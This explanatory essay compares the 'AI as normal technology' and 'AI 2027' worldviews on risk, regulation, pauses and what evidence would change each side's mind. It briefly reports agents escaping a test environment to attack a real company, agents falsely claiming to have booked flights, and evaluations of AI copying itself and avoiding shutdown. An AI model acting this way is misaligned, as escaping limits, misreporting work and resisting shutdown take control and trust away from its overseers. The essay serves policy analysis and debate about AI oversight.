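Alexander thinks setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category were coherent, because people made the same mistake over COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought about the virus. "Growthers" saw it spreading fast in Wuhan and extrapolated to a global pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world usually doesn't change very quickly. The growthers relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread equally well in other countries. Alexander argues that the conditions for a pandemic were already visible, and that people should have acted on their best guess. He accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of assuming that when we are uncertain enough about a danger, we should act as if we knew we were safe.

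The comparison with Covid is a good argument against treating a lack of proof of danger as a sign of safety. When infections double every few days, a government that waits a month for proof faces a far larger problem. But in early 2020, epidemiologists had a reference class of earlier pandemics and models of exponential growth that they could check against daily case counts. Narayanan and Kapoor say both kinds of evidence are missing for AI. Alexander replies that people dismissed the danger of Covid as unproven anyway. That shows they used the evidence badly, but the dispute about AI is over whether comparable evidence exists.

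He also considers the objection that he picked a justified alarm and ignored unjustified ones, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. He says he is only asking people to use their best tools for deciding under uncertainty, probably a mixture of expert judgment, risk-benefit analysis and common sense. This is reasonable, but then the comparison doesn't show what people using those tools would decide about AI.

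Alexander interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as telling governments to ignore speculative risks, but acknowledges that they never say so explicitly. They want more research on risks, early warning systems, and defences that would also help against a misaligned AI. These measures are like buying masks and tests in February 2020. The COVID-19 comparison supports this kind of cheap preparation more clearly than it supports an expensive restriction like closing borders.

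### Preparing for a distant problem

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that we can usefully prepare for what comes after the world they describe. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have considered how to prepare for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers. The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work in the journal Jotwell in June 2026, calls this their more important argument for lawyers. If it is right, safety laws written now for superintelligence would address the wrong problems. Ohm also likes the word "normal" because it puts the burden of proof on people who claim that AI is unlike any earlier technology.

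Alexander answers that a crisis 25 or even 200 years away would still deserve some basic preparation, since we blame earlier generations for overusing antibiotics, failing to build nuclear power stations and leaving us with debt. But in each case people could have known roughly what would help, such as prescribing fewer antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we don't yet know what would help against a future superintelligence. Alexander's argument works better as a reply to Ohm. A homeowner who can't prove that her house will burn down may still be wise to insure it, so we can't work out how much precaution to take just from who bears the burden of proof.

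### Why a restriction needs better evidence

Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that a government needs a better reason for restricting its citizens than a disputed belief which a reasonable person could reject. Requiring a licence to develop an AI model could violate this principle, but funding research on defences would not. They see no clear way to quantify a violation, so they don't think a cost-benefit calculation can capture it.

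In his dialogue with Cotra, Narayanan called this asymmetry "enormous". He predicted that governments would quickly lose legitimacy if they took heavy-handed measures against speculative risks. He cited SB 1047, the AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Narayanan considered the bill relatively weak, but powerful companies and scholars who objected in principle to government overreach still opposed it. He expects stronger measures to provoke stronger opposition.

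Alexander asks whether laws against discrimination by AI would meet the same standard, since they also restrict freedom and some people reject their premises. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan give criteria that suggest an answer. They call a government intervention more "extraordinary", and in need of a better justification, the more of these features it has:

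- it responds to harms that people anticipate, not harms that have happened;
- it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm;
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration.

If a legislature bans employers from using an AI that has been shown to discriminate, the law has none of these features. A licence requirement for every powerful model would have at least the first two if it was meant to stop criminals from misusing AI. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing low on the scale and call export controls on chips a modest intervention.

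Kapoor and Narayanan fear that stronger controls would keep growing. Nuclear non-proliferation was enormously costly, but governments could partly enforce it because bombs need hard-to-obtain enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, so they expect governments to need ever more authority over what people may build and publish. They also cite earlier overreactions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The American government also tried to restrict encryption, the technology that later made online banking and shopping possible.

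These precedents are selective, as Kapoor and Narayanan partly admit when they note that Americans accepted more FBI surveillance after terrorists began to use dynamite. The encryption case shows that a government can restrict a technology too much, but not whether AI is more like encryption or enriched uranium.

Narayanan and Kapoor also object that drastic measures would do harm if AI proves normal. If only a few companies are allowed to build powerful models, those companies gain market power, many products share the same flaws, and fewer outside researchers can study how the models work. They think the main dangers of normal AI would be inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power, and that drastic measures would make these worse. They therefore doubt that policymakers can find a compromise between the two views on such measures.

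Alexander disputes the trade-off. He doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the big companies alone, and he says hardly any safety group does. Most real proposals regulate companies or involve treaties between countries, and he argues that these reduce both concentration of power and the risk of misalignment. His argument is a good answer for rules that bind only the largest developers, because such rules don't have to protect them from competitors. It doesn't remove the worry about giving governments more power.

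Ohm, who sympathises with Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks they rely too much on resilience. He would rather they confronted the small number of investors who stand to profit from AI. So someone can accept that AI is normal technology and still want stronger intervention than Narayanan and Kapoor do.

### The smallpox trial

Cotra tested how far Narayanan's caution about restrictions goes with a hypothetical case. She asked him to imagine that a randomised trial in 2025 had found that AI could talk ordinary high school students through making smallpox, including helping them order DNA fragments and get past the sellers' identity checks. Would he support pausing AI development until those checks were stronger and AI reliably failed at the task?

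Narayanan hoped that regular testing would reveal the danger earlier, so that governments could respond by degrees. He thought, with low confidence, that they should concentrate on screening the materials and checking buyers' identities. A pause seemed to him one of the least effective responses. Cotra then asked about an unlucky case in which the first such trial finds that AI can already do this. Narayanan said he could see "some version of a pause being warranted", on these conditions:

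- open models are not competitive with the best closed ones, since otherwise attackers could simply use an open model;
- a pause would actually affect attackers' access to the capability;
- the evidence from the trial is compelling enough.

So Narayanan does not reject a pause in principle, and he could come to support one if a capability were demonstrated. But Cotra objected that if nobody restricts open models before the trial, his condition about them may fail just when a pause is most needed. She asked whether governments should restrict open models in advance to keep a pause possible. Narayanan saw some value in keeping that option, but wanted to know whether AI's advice was really what attackers lacked, and how the restriction compared with other defences. He was not sure the restriction was justified even on utilitarian grounds, and he thought the loss of freedom also counted against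 it.

By May 2026, he and Kapoor judged that open models were only months behind the best closed ones. If they are right, a pause would do little to keep a dangerous capability from attackers for long, however convincing the trial was. This objection to a pause is about how fast AI spreads, and it would still apply if the two sides agreed about what AI can do.

Cotra thought she and Narayanan differed most on how quickly, and with how little warning, these risks might emerge. Narayanan expects continuous progress, partly because researchers can choose to measure it at every stage. He said that without a continuous measure to watch, the argument for restrictions has the same structure as asking for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. If he shared Cotra's expectations about warning, he would have to choose between restricting people on weak evidence and risking having no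 time to respond.

### The same probability, different policies

Two sides could agree about the risk and still disagree about policy because they weigh the drawbacks of a restriction differently. Suppose both give AI catastrophe a 5% probability and count the loss as 100 units, so the expected loss is 5 units. A proposed restriction would remove a fifth of the risk, so its expected benefit is 1 unit. One side counts the lost freedom and other drawbacks as 0.5 units and supports the restriction. The other counts them as 2 units and rejects it.

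But with these numbers, the two sides disagree only when the risk is between 2.5% and 10%. The side that puts the harm of the restriction at 0.5 units supports it when the risk is above 2.5%, and the side that puts the harm at 2 units supports it when the risk is above 10%. If both came to believe that the risk was 30%, the expected benefit would rise to 6 units and both would support the restriction. A large enough change of mind about capability could therefore overcome a difference in values.

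The example also assumes that the restriction works. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that some restrictions might increase risk. If this one raised the risk by a tenth, it would add half a unit of expected loss, and even a side that placed no value on freedom should reject it.

It also leaves out the chance to learn more. Suppose the 5% is speculative in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, with a one in ten chance that the true risk is 50% and a nine in ten chance that it is zero. If researchers could find out which for free, both sides would adopt the restriction only after learning that the risk was 50%, when its benefit would be 10 units. The table shows each side's expected gain from the restriction, after subtracting its price:

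| Price of the restriction | Adopt it now | Wait for research that will finish in time | Wait for research with an even chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the research is sure to finish in time, both sides do better by waiting for it. This helps explain why both support transparency, audits, whistleblower protection and expertise in government, which produce evidence with little loss of freedom. If the research has only an even chance of finishing in time, the side that sees less harm in early restrictions does slightly better by acting at once, while the other still does better by waiting.

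Alexander estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor are about 75% allies and 25% opponents. Their opposition matters much more once somebody seriously proposes a restriction. Until then it matters little, because governments have yet to carry out many of the measures both sides want.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow down capability improvements when safeguards can't keep pace. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to act as coherent agents. He now thought an extra year or two could substantially reduce the risk if companies used it to improve alignment. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis responded favourably.

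In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He notes that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. This argument is also about legitimacy, but it favours public regulation over voluntary restraint by companies.

Amodei set out principles for legislation in a second essay, published on 30 November. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the principles cover risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators with the same access as employees, a limit on how fast AI may improve AI, and the overall pace of development.

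On the AI 2027 side, Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, supports the risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and agrees that governments should be able to block a model's release and its use inside a company. But he wants to go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If that fails, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of delay, far longer than the American lead.

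Lifland has modelled how much the milder measures would achieve. Amodei proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that delaying the main training run of a new model by six weeks, without stopping other research, would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. He stresses that the estimates for the waiting period are very uncertain. They also assume rapid self-improvement, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt, so they can't persuade someone who rejects that assumption.

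The normal-technology authors kept their emphasis on resilience. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that their framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, which he thinks we should take seriously. On 10 November, between Amodei's two essays, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They summarise its worldview in four theses, none of which calls for a slowdown. They want a broad range of defences centred on resilience, and better evidence about self-improvement and the spread of AI.

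We can partly infer how they would judge the proposals. Narayanan told Cotra that he strongly supported giving outsiders a deep view of how AI companies use their own systems, so he would probably welcome embedded evaluators. He added that people who couldn't get even this lighter intervention adopted should not ask for a stronger one. A government power to block new models is close to the licensing that he and Kapoor warned about in May, and Lifland's pause would go further.

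Yet by their own criteria, a law to slow AI companies looked less extraordinary after the summer's incidents. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, so some harm had already happened, and the law would restrict the companies whose systems had caused it. A law passed by Congress would also follow the normal process. But most of its justification would still be precautionary, because the attack was far smaller than the catastrophe that a slowdown is meant to prevent.

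Lifland's case for a long pause depends heavily on capability. If he stopped expecting superintelligence, he would have little reason to seek many years of delay, though he might still want audits. If Narayanan came to expect superintelligence within five years, the effect on his position would be less straightforward. He and Kapoor already advise governments to be ready to change course, so he might well support stronger measures. But his standard for legitimacy concerns what reasonable people can reject, so changing his own mind would not be enough to make a restriction legitimate. The evidence would also have to convince the people whose freedom the restriction limited.

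## What the participants call the crux, and what would change their minds

Nearly everyone in this dispute has named a different crux. Narayanan and Kokotajlo came close to agreeing on how their views differ in June 2025, when Narayanan accepted Kokotajlo's two-part summary of their differences. Only one part was about how capable AI will become.

### What each side wrote

Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project, thinks the main disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. He calls it "paradigmatic" and says the strongest answer to Narayanan and Kapoor is everything his team has published. If he is right about self-improvement, there is little point in arguing about hospitals and courts separately.

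In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that he had misidentified their cruxes. They declined to answer him point by point because they felt he had talked past them and expected to do the same to him. They don't state their crux in a sentence, but they count as a supporter anyone who accepts that a long causal chain runs from capability to social effects, whatever effects that person expects. Their crux is therefore roughly whether better AI in a laboratory can shorten that chain. They admit that the thesis seems almost tautological to people who share it, which makes it hard to say what would persuade them to give it up.

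Cotra thought the biggest difference was how quickly, and with how little warning, dangerous AI might emerge. In her dialogue with Narayanan, she described a range of ways to build advanced AI, from somebody inventing a brilliant algorithm in a basement to companies gathering billions of data points for each job. She hoped it would require gathering that data, because harms would then appear in small forms first, but she thought the basement algorithm was plausible enough to worry about. She also suspected that AI companies were making only the products they needed to keep investors interested while they pursued superintelligence. Narayanan agreed that some executives had described this strategy, but he thought the companies had put far more work into products than they had wanted to.

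Cotra's crux is partly about capability and partly about how visible its growth is. She and Narayanan could agree that an AI will reach a given level of capability in 2032 and still disagree about whether the rest of the world will notice the progress beforehand.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, who belongs to neither camp, describes a debate about "speed and shoggoths" in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. Farrell uses shoggoths, the servants who rebel against their masters in an H. P. Lovecraft story, to stand for AI with an agenda of its own. Whether AI will have its own aims is a separate question from how capable it will be, since a system could be very good at answering questions without having any aims. Farrell thinks both sides also neglect the political struggle over who benefits from a new technology. Two people could agree about everything AI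 can do and still take opposite sides in that struggle.

### Kokotajlo and Narayanan in June 2025

Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought Kokotajlo and Narayanan together publicly that November to look for common ground, before either of their documents appeared. Their debate on the Limitless Podcast seven months later shows more precisely where they disagree, because each kept asking the other what he meant.

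Kokotajlo asked when Narayanan expected events to diverge from "AI 2027". Narayanan said that 2027 would look more or less like 2025, and that differences would build up over decades. Kokotajlo also expected 2027 to look like 2025, so an ordinary-looking 2027 would favour neither of them. In his scenario, capabilities advance rapidly inside the AI companies that year but transform the economy only in 2028.

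They then found that they meant different things by "superintelligence". Narayanan disputed the idea itself, because he thinks most tasks are like writing and few are like chess. Faster calculation does little for a writer, who needs knowledge of the world, and there is a limit to how persuasive any text can be. Kokotajlo replied that his definition allows for such limits, since it requires an AI to be at least slightly better than the best humans at every relevant task, including acting on its own in pursuit of goals. Narayanan asked why a slight advantage would transform the economy.

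Kokotajlo's answer relied on speed, starting from how fast American car factories switched to making aircraft in the Second World War. He guessed that SpaceX works about five times as fast as Boeing, and that superintelligences might improve on the best humans by a factor of three to five. That would let them transform the economy in about a year.

Narayanan objected that one fast surgeon does little to speed up a hospital, because the slowest part of the process sets the pace.

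Kokotajlo then suggested that Narayanan didn't expect superintelligence soon, and separately thought that it wouldn't transform the economy that fast even if it existed. Narayanan agreed. This is good evidence against a single crux, because people on both sides accepted this description, and Narayanan would still hold the second view if he changed his mind about the first. But the two views partly overlap, because one of his reasons for expecting slow change is that he thinks AI will be only slightly better than people at most work, which is a claim about capability.

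Kokotajlo then argued that even a slight advantage would be enough if it covered every task. He imagined a million aliens landing on Earth, each slightly better than the best humans at every task, with a population that doubled every six months. At that rate they would outnumber humanity in about six and a half years. Narayanan replied that treating AI as an alien colony was "a choice", because nobody has to let groups of AI systems work unsupervised or control resources.

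### Whether caution pays

Later in the debate each man named a crux, and both cruxes were about caution. Narayanan described a case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information and a court made the airline cover the customer's losses. He expects this kind of liability to force companies to find ways to control AI before using it for anything serious. He counts insurance against chatbot errors, which one start-up already sells, as a form of control.

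Kokotajlo accepted that most companies were rightly cautious in 2025, but he didn't expect their caution to last once superintelligence arrived. He predicted that Narayanan would write op-eds against trusting such systems, and that the president and other powerful people would shout him down because China was using AI everywhere. For Narayanan, the crux was whether companies lose business by keeping adequate oversight. He thinks they don't, because they can stop short of full autonomy without having a person approve every decision.

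As a simple rule, a company will drop oversight if the extra profit exceeds the expected cost of accidents. Suppose accidents without oversight would cost a company 5% of its profits in an average year. The company would keep oversight if dropping it raised profits by 2%, but would be strongly tempted to drop it if that raised profits by 50%. Narayanan expects slight gains in fields such as law and medicine, while Kokotajlo expects massive gains in many fields, so much of their crux about caution is about capability. But courts and legislators set the cost of accidents, and Kokotajlo expects politicians to remove rules that slow AI down, so the two could agree about the gains and still make different predictions.

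Kokotajlo and Narayanan came closest to a shared crux when they discussed timelines, because both would revise their hopes for control if they changed their minds about when very powerful AI will arrive. Kokotajlo asked what would happen if it arrived by the end of 2027. Narayanan said he would then have been "massively wrong" about timelines, and that "we're in a bad place" if research on control hadn't sped up as well. Kokotajlo said he would feel much more optimistic if superintelligence were another 15 years away.

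Narayanan had another objection that doesn't depend on dates. He thinks that if people put AI in charge of factories, give it legal authority or let it own wealth, "we've already lost", even without a catastrophe, because giving AI that power is incompatible with democracy. He added that most people outside Silicon Valley would find even the utopian version dystopian. Kokotajlo agreed that a civilisation that has to rely on alignment has already made a mistake. He wants to intervene before anyone builds superintelligence, when the companies are still weak enough to stop. Narayanan would rather intervene where hospitals, banks and law firms decide how to use AI. He thinks the public would resist an authoritarian partnership between AI companies and the state.

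Lifland and Kapoor had reached a similar point on 6 May, in a debate held by Americans for Responsible Innovation. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, they disagreed mainly about whether more capable AI necessarily becomes more powerful. Kapoor expected people to keep a lasting role in checking what AI does. Lifland thought this role would last only until AI became better than people at checking AI. He conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but considered it much less likely than his own.

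### Two worldviews and the missing middle

Narayanan and Kapoor explain these misunderstandings by describing the two positions as worldviews. A worldview includes assumptions, vocabulary, ways of interpreting evidence, methods of inquiry, predictions and possibly values, all of which support one another. For example, someone who assumes that human ability includes our tools will compare AI with a person using AI, and will see a better model as making people more capable. Someone who compares AI with an unaided person will see the same model as a step towards being overtaken. They can't work out which comparison to use from the model's test scores.

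Narayanan and Kapoor say the AI 2027 team asked them what 2035 or 2045 would look like, and considered it a weakness that they had no scenario to offer. They think such scenarios make sense only within the team's worldview, because in their own, human choices could lead to very different futures. They call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. This complicates the search for a crux, because what people believe could affect which side turns out to be right. In the Limitless Podcast debate, Narayanan worried that "AI 2027" would encourage the arms race it describes. Kokotajlo said this was his own greatest concern about having written it, but he had gambled that a warning would do more good than harm.

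Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude that a position assembled from parts of both worldviews risks being inconsistent, and that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about their whole worldview. As an invented example, suppose a worldview makes three claims, each with a 30% chance of being false. If the claims are independent, there is a 44% chance that exactly one is false and less than a 3% chance that all three are. If the claims are either all true or all false, there is a 30% chance that all three are false and no chance that only one is. Someone whose claims are linked in this way should react strongly to good evidence against any one of them. That is hard to square with Narayanan and Kapoor's statement that self-improvement isn't a crux for them, but it fits the doubt they admit in their footnote.

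Another passage in the same guide weakens the claim that there is no stable middle. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a reader can coherently accept their argument about the economy without accepting the one about safety, as Derek Thompson does, and that is a middle position.

The two passages are consistent if the worldview consists of two separate arguments that rest on shared premises. The main one, as stated, is that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on how we define it. A reader who accepts this premise can still accept or reject either argument, but one who rejects it has to reconsider both, though not equally. Narayanan's answers to Kokotajlo suggest that his confidence about safety would fall most, while he would still expect organisations to change slowly. The claim about worldviews therefore gives some support to the idea of a capability crux, because the main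 premise behind both arguments is about capability.

*On different worldviews*, which leans towards the normal-technology side, says the camps differ less in their concrete predictions than in whether they put AI at the centre of events. It compares the normal-technology view to a null hypothesis, the default that researchers keep until they have enough evidence to reject it. That may be why supporters of the view find it hard to say what they are predicting. But scientists normally say in advance what evidence would make them reject a null hypothesis, and Narayanan has partly done this.

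### What would change Narayanan's mind

In an April 2025 dialogue, Cotra pressed Narayanan for observations that would separate their views, and he named or accepted several. Some of these can now be compared with later events.

| Observation | How Narayanan said he would respond |
|---|---|
| By 2025 or 2026, a general personal assistant that works without special setup, sends emails and books flights | He would significantly change his evaluation, and want to know how half a dozen barriers fell so fast |
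| An agent that reliably shops or plans weddings, but is too slow and expensive to sell | He would find it "super convincing", since he expects costs to fall |
| A real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to a client, that AI learns mostly or entirely in a laboratory | He would count it as the most convincing kind of experiment on how far skills transfer |
| AI companies giving AI broad authority, including over purchasing and large sums of money | He would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed |
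| Attackers gaining on defenders in cybersecurity as AI improves | He would accept that there may be a level of capability at which to consider braking |
| Better reasoning making up for a poor grasp of context | He would shift his views, though he doubts that it will happen |

He tests each new model's grasp of context by playing rock-paper-scissors with it in a chat and letting it move first. He always wins because he sees its move before making his own. When he asked one model why he was so good at the game, it missed this explanation and suggested that he could read robot minds.

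The deadline for the personal assistant is the end of 2026. But in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint article published in Asterisk in November 2025, both sides allowed that AI might still be unable to book flights reliably at the end of 2029. It might get distracted by the airline's website, fail, and then claim to have booked the ticket. The only comparable figures from late 2026 are for research, where OpenAI's agents still failed at about half of the tasks that take a person two to four hours. Errands are easier in some ways, but few people would give their credit card to an assistant that failed that often.

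If a reliable assistant came out, Narayanan would have good reason to change his mind, but its absence would be only weak evidence that he is right. Suppose the AI 2027 side had given such an assistant a 20% chance of appearing by the end of 2026, and the normal-technology side had given it 5%. If it appeared, the odds in favour of the AI 2027 side would be four times as high. If it didn't, they would fall by only about a sixth.

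In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company, Hugging Face, from a test environment. They had clearly learned a skill in the laboratory that worked outside it. But hacking is unusually easy to practise in a laboratory, because a copy of a computer system behaves much like the original. It is much harder to simulate a client who is upset and leaves out half the facts. The attack is therefore weak evidence against Narayanan's speed limit, which concerns work that developers can't simulate. It also doesn't establish that attackers are gaining on defenders, because one incident can't show a trend. For that, Narayanan wants repeated measurements of automated attack against automated defence.

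AI companies have moved some way towards the remaining condition, broad authority for AI. Their agents now do much of the coding, but people still review the work and supply most of the ideas. Cotra had asked about AI at the level of a team leader, which staff would defer to and trust with money. The evidence from 2026 doesn't show AI with that much authority.

Narayanan and Kapoor haven't announced a change of mind. In an interview for Persuasion, Narayanan discussed why AI would transform the world over decades, not months. But in his July 2026 talk, he said his framework depends on there being no discontinuity, such as one caused by self-improvement. In 2025, he and Kapoor had left that doubt to a footnote. Narayanan's crux now looks closer to Alexander's, though he would still need to see a discontinuity, not just faster research, to change his mind.

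### What would change the AI 2027 authors' minds

Kokotajlo was less specific about what would change his mind. In the Limitless Podcast debate, he said he could imagine the current wave of progress petering out, leaving many useful applications of language models but not the "core dynamo" of AI automating AI research. He said he might then agree with Narayanan about 2030.

Like Alexander, he doubts that human performance is near its limit, and he also gave a testable reason for this doubt. In many fields, a few people are far more productive than ordinary professionals, so he expects the limit to lie some way above the best person so far. If top performers were bunched closely together, he would take this as a sign that they were approaching a limit. Researchers could look for such bunching field by field, but it would be imperfect evidence, because people who share the same training and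 tools can also bunch together. For example, forecasters might all do about equally well because they read the same polls, and an AI that could find better information would still beat them.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have already changed their minds about dates. In June 2025, Kokotajlo thought that a self-sustaining economy of robots and automated factories would probably exist by 2030, a little less than a year after superintelligence. By November, according to the joint article in Asterisk, his median estimate for the arrival of strong AGI was 2030. The robot economy would have to come later, so he could no longer have thought it would probably exist by then. He made this large revision in five months without giving up the mechanism behind his forecast, and a forecaster can move a date several times in this way without ever admitting that the mechanism was wrong.

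It would help if AI 2027 gave a date for admitting this. Alexander, writing for the AI Futures Project in the summer of 2025, expected the loop to begin within two to ten years. If it hasn't begun by the summer of 2035, his central claim will have failed. Ten years is a long time for governments to wait, and the two sides would also have to agree on what counts as the loop.

### Measuring the difference in advance

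The Forecasting Research Institute had tried to find faster tests for a similar dispute. Its 2024 paper, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The 22 participants included AI experts who gave a median 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and sceptics, mostly superforecasters, who gave 0.12%. They looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

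They found no question that explained much of the gap. They expected one of the best questions to narrow the twenty-point gap by only about one percentage point. This figure is an average over the possible answers, so a question can score badly even if one answer would matter a lot. An answer that would close ten points of the gap but has only a 10% chance of coming up adds one point to the average. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The experts gave a 40% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

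These results apply only partly to this dispute. The participants were estimating the risk of catastrophe, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly predict the pace of change and give no probabilities. One of the best questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. This would be a poor question for Narayanan, because he already advises everyone to assume that models can escape. But participants in the CSET workshop of July 2025 had the same difficulty finding useful near-term questions. The agreement about the next thousand years also has a parallel here, since Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks.

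Narayanan suggested another method to Cotra, which was to collect many indicators for each worldview and use human judgment to decide which worldview fits them better. Forecasters prefer narrow questions with clear answers, but a claim such as "the outside world limits the speed of AI progress" is too broad for that. Weak indicators can add up. If ten independent observations each favour one view by odds of 1.5 to 1, together they favour it by about 58 to 1. The method fails, however, if the two sides can't agree which view an observation favours, as has happened with the figures on adoption.

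*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, from around the start of 2025, lists signs of progress towards AGI, including AI agents that complete longer tasks in open environments, resist tricks, and fit into a workplace as a new employee would. On a fast path to AGI, it expects major progress on many of these indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026. It would not treat slow adoption caused by regulation or inertia as a sign of slow progress, unless it also slows AI development itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would count the same slow adoption as evidence for their main claim. The list can therefore help estimate when AGI will arrive, but it can't settle what would happen to the rest of the economy afterwards.

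In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor announced plans to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, until then mainly a better way of running benchmarks on AI agents, into an early warning system. It would identify when agents had become capable enough to transform particular fields. They said it would measure current capabilities without making predictions, and that reaching that level of capability would be necessary for a transformation but not always sufficient.

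An early warning system of this kind could separate the two parts of the diagnosis that Narayanan and Kokotajlo accepted. Suppose it showed that agents could reliably do most legal work. If law firms then took 20 years to reorganise, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about barriers outside the technology. If most firms reorganised within two years, they would have been wrong about those barriers, even if they had accurately predicted when the agents would arrive. In the joint article in Asterisk, both sides said they were continuing to develop metrics to help distinguish their two futures in advance, but they didn't say which metrics, or what result would make either side concede.
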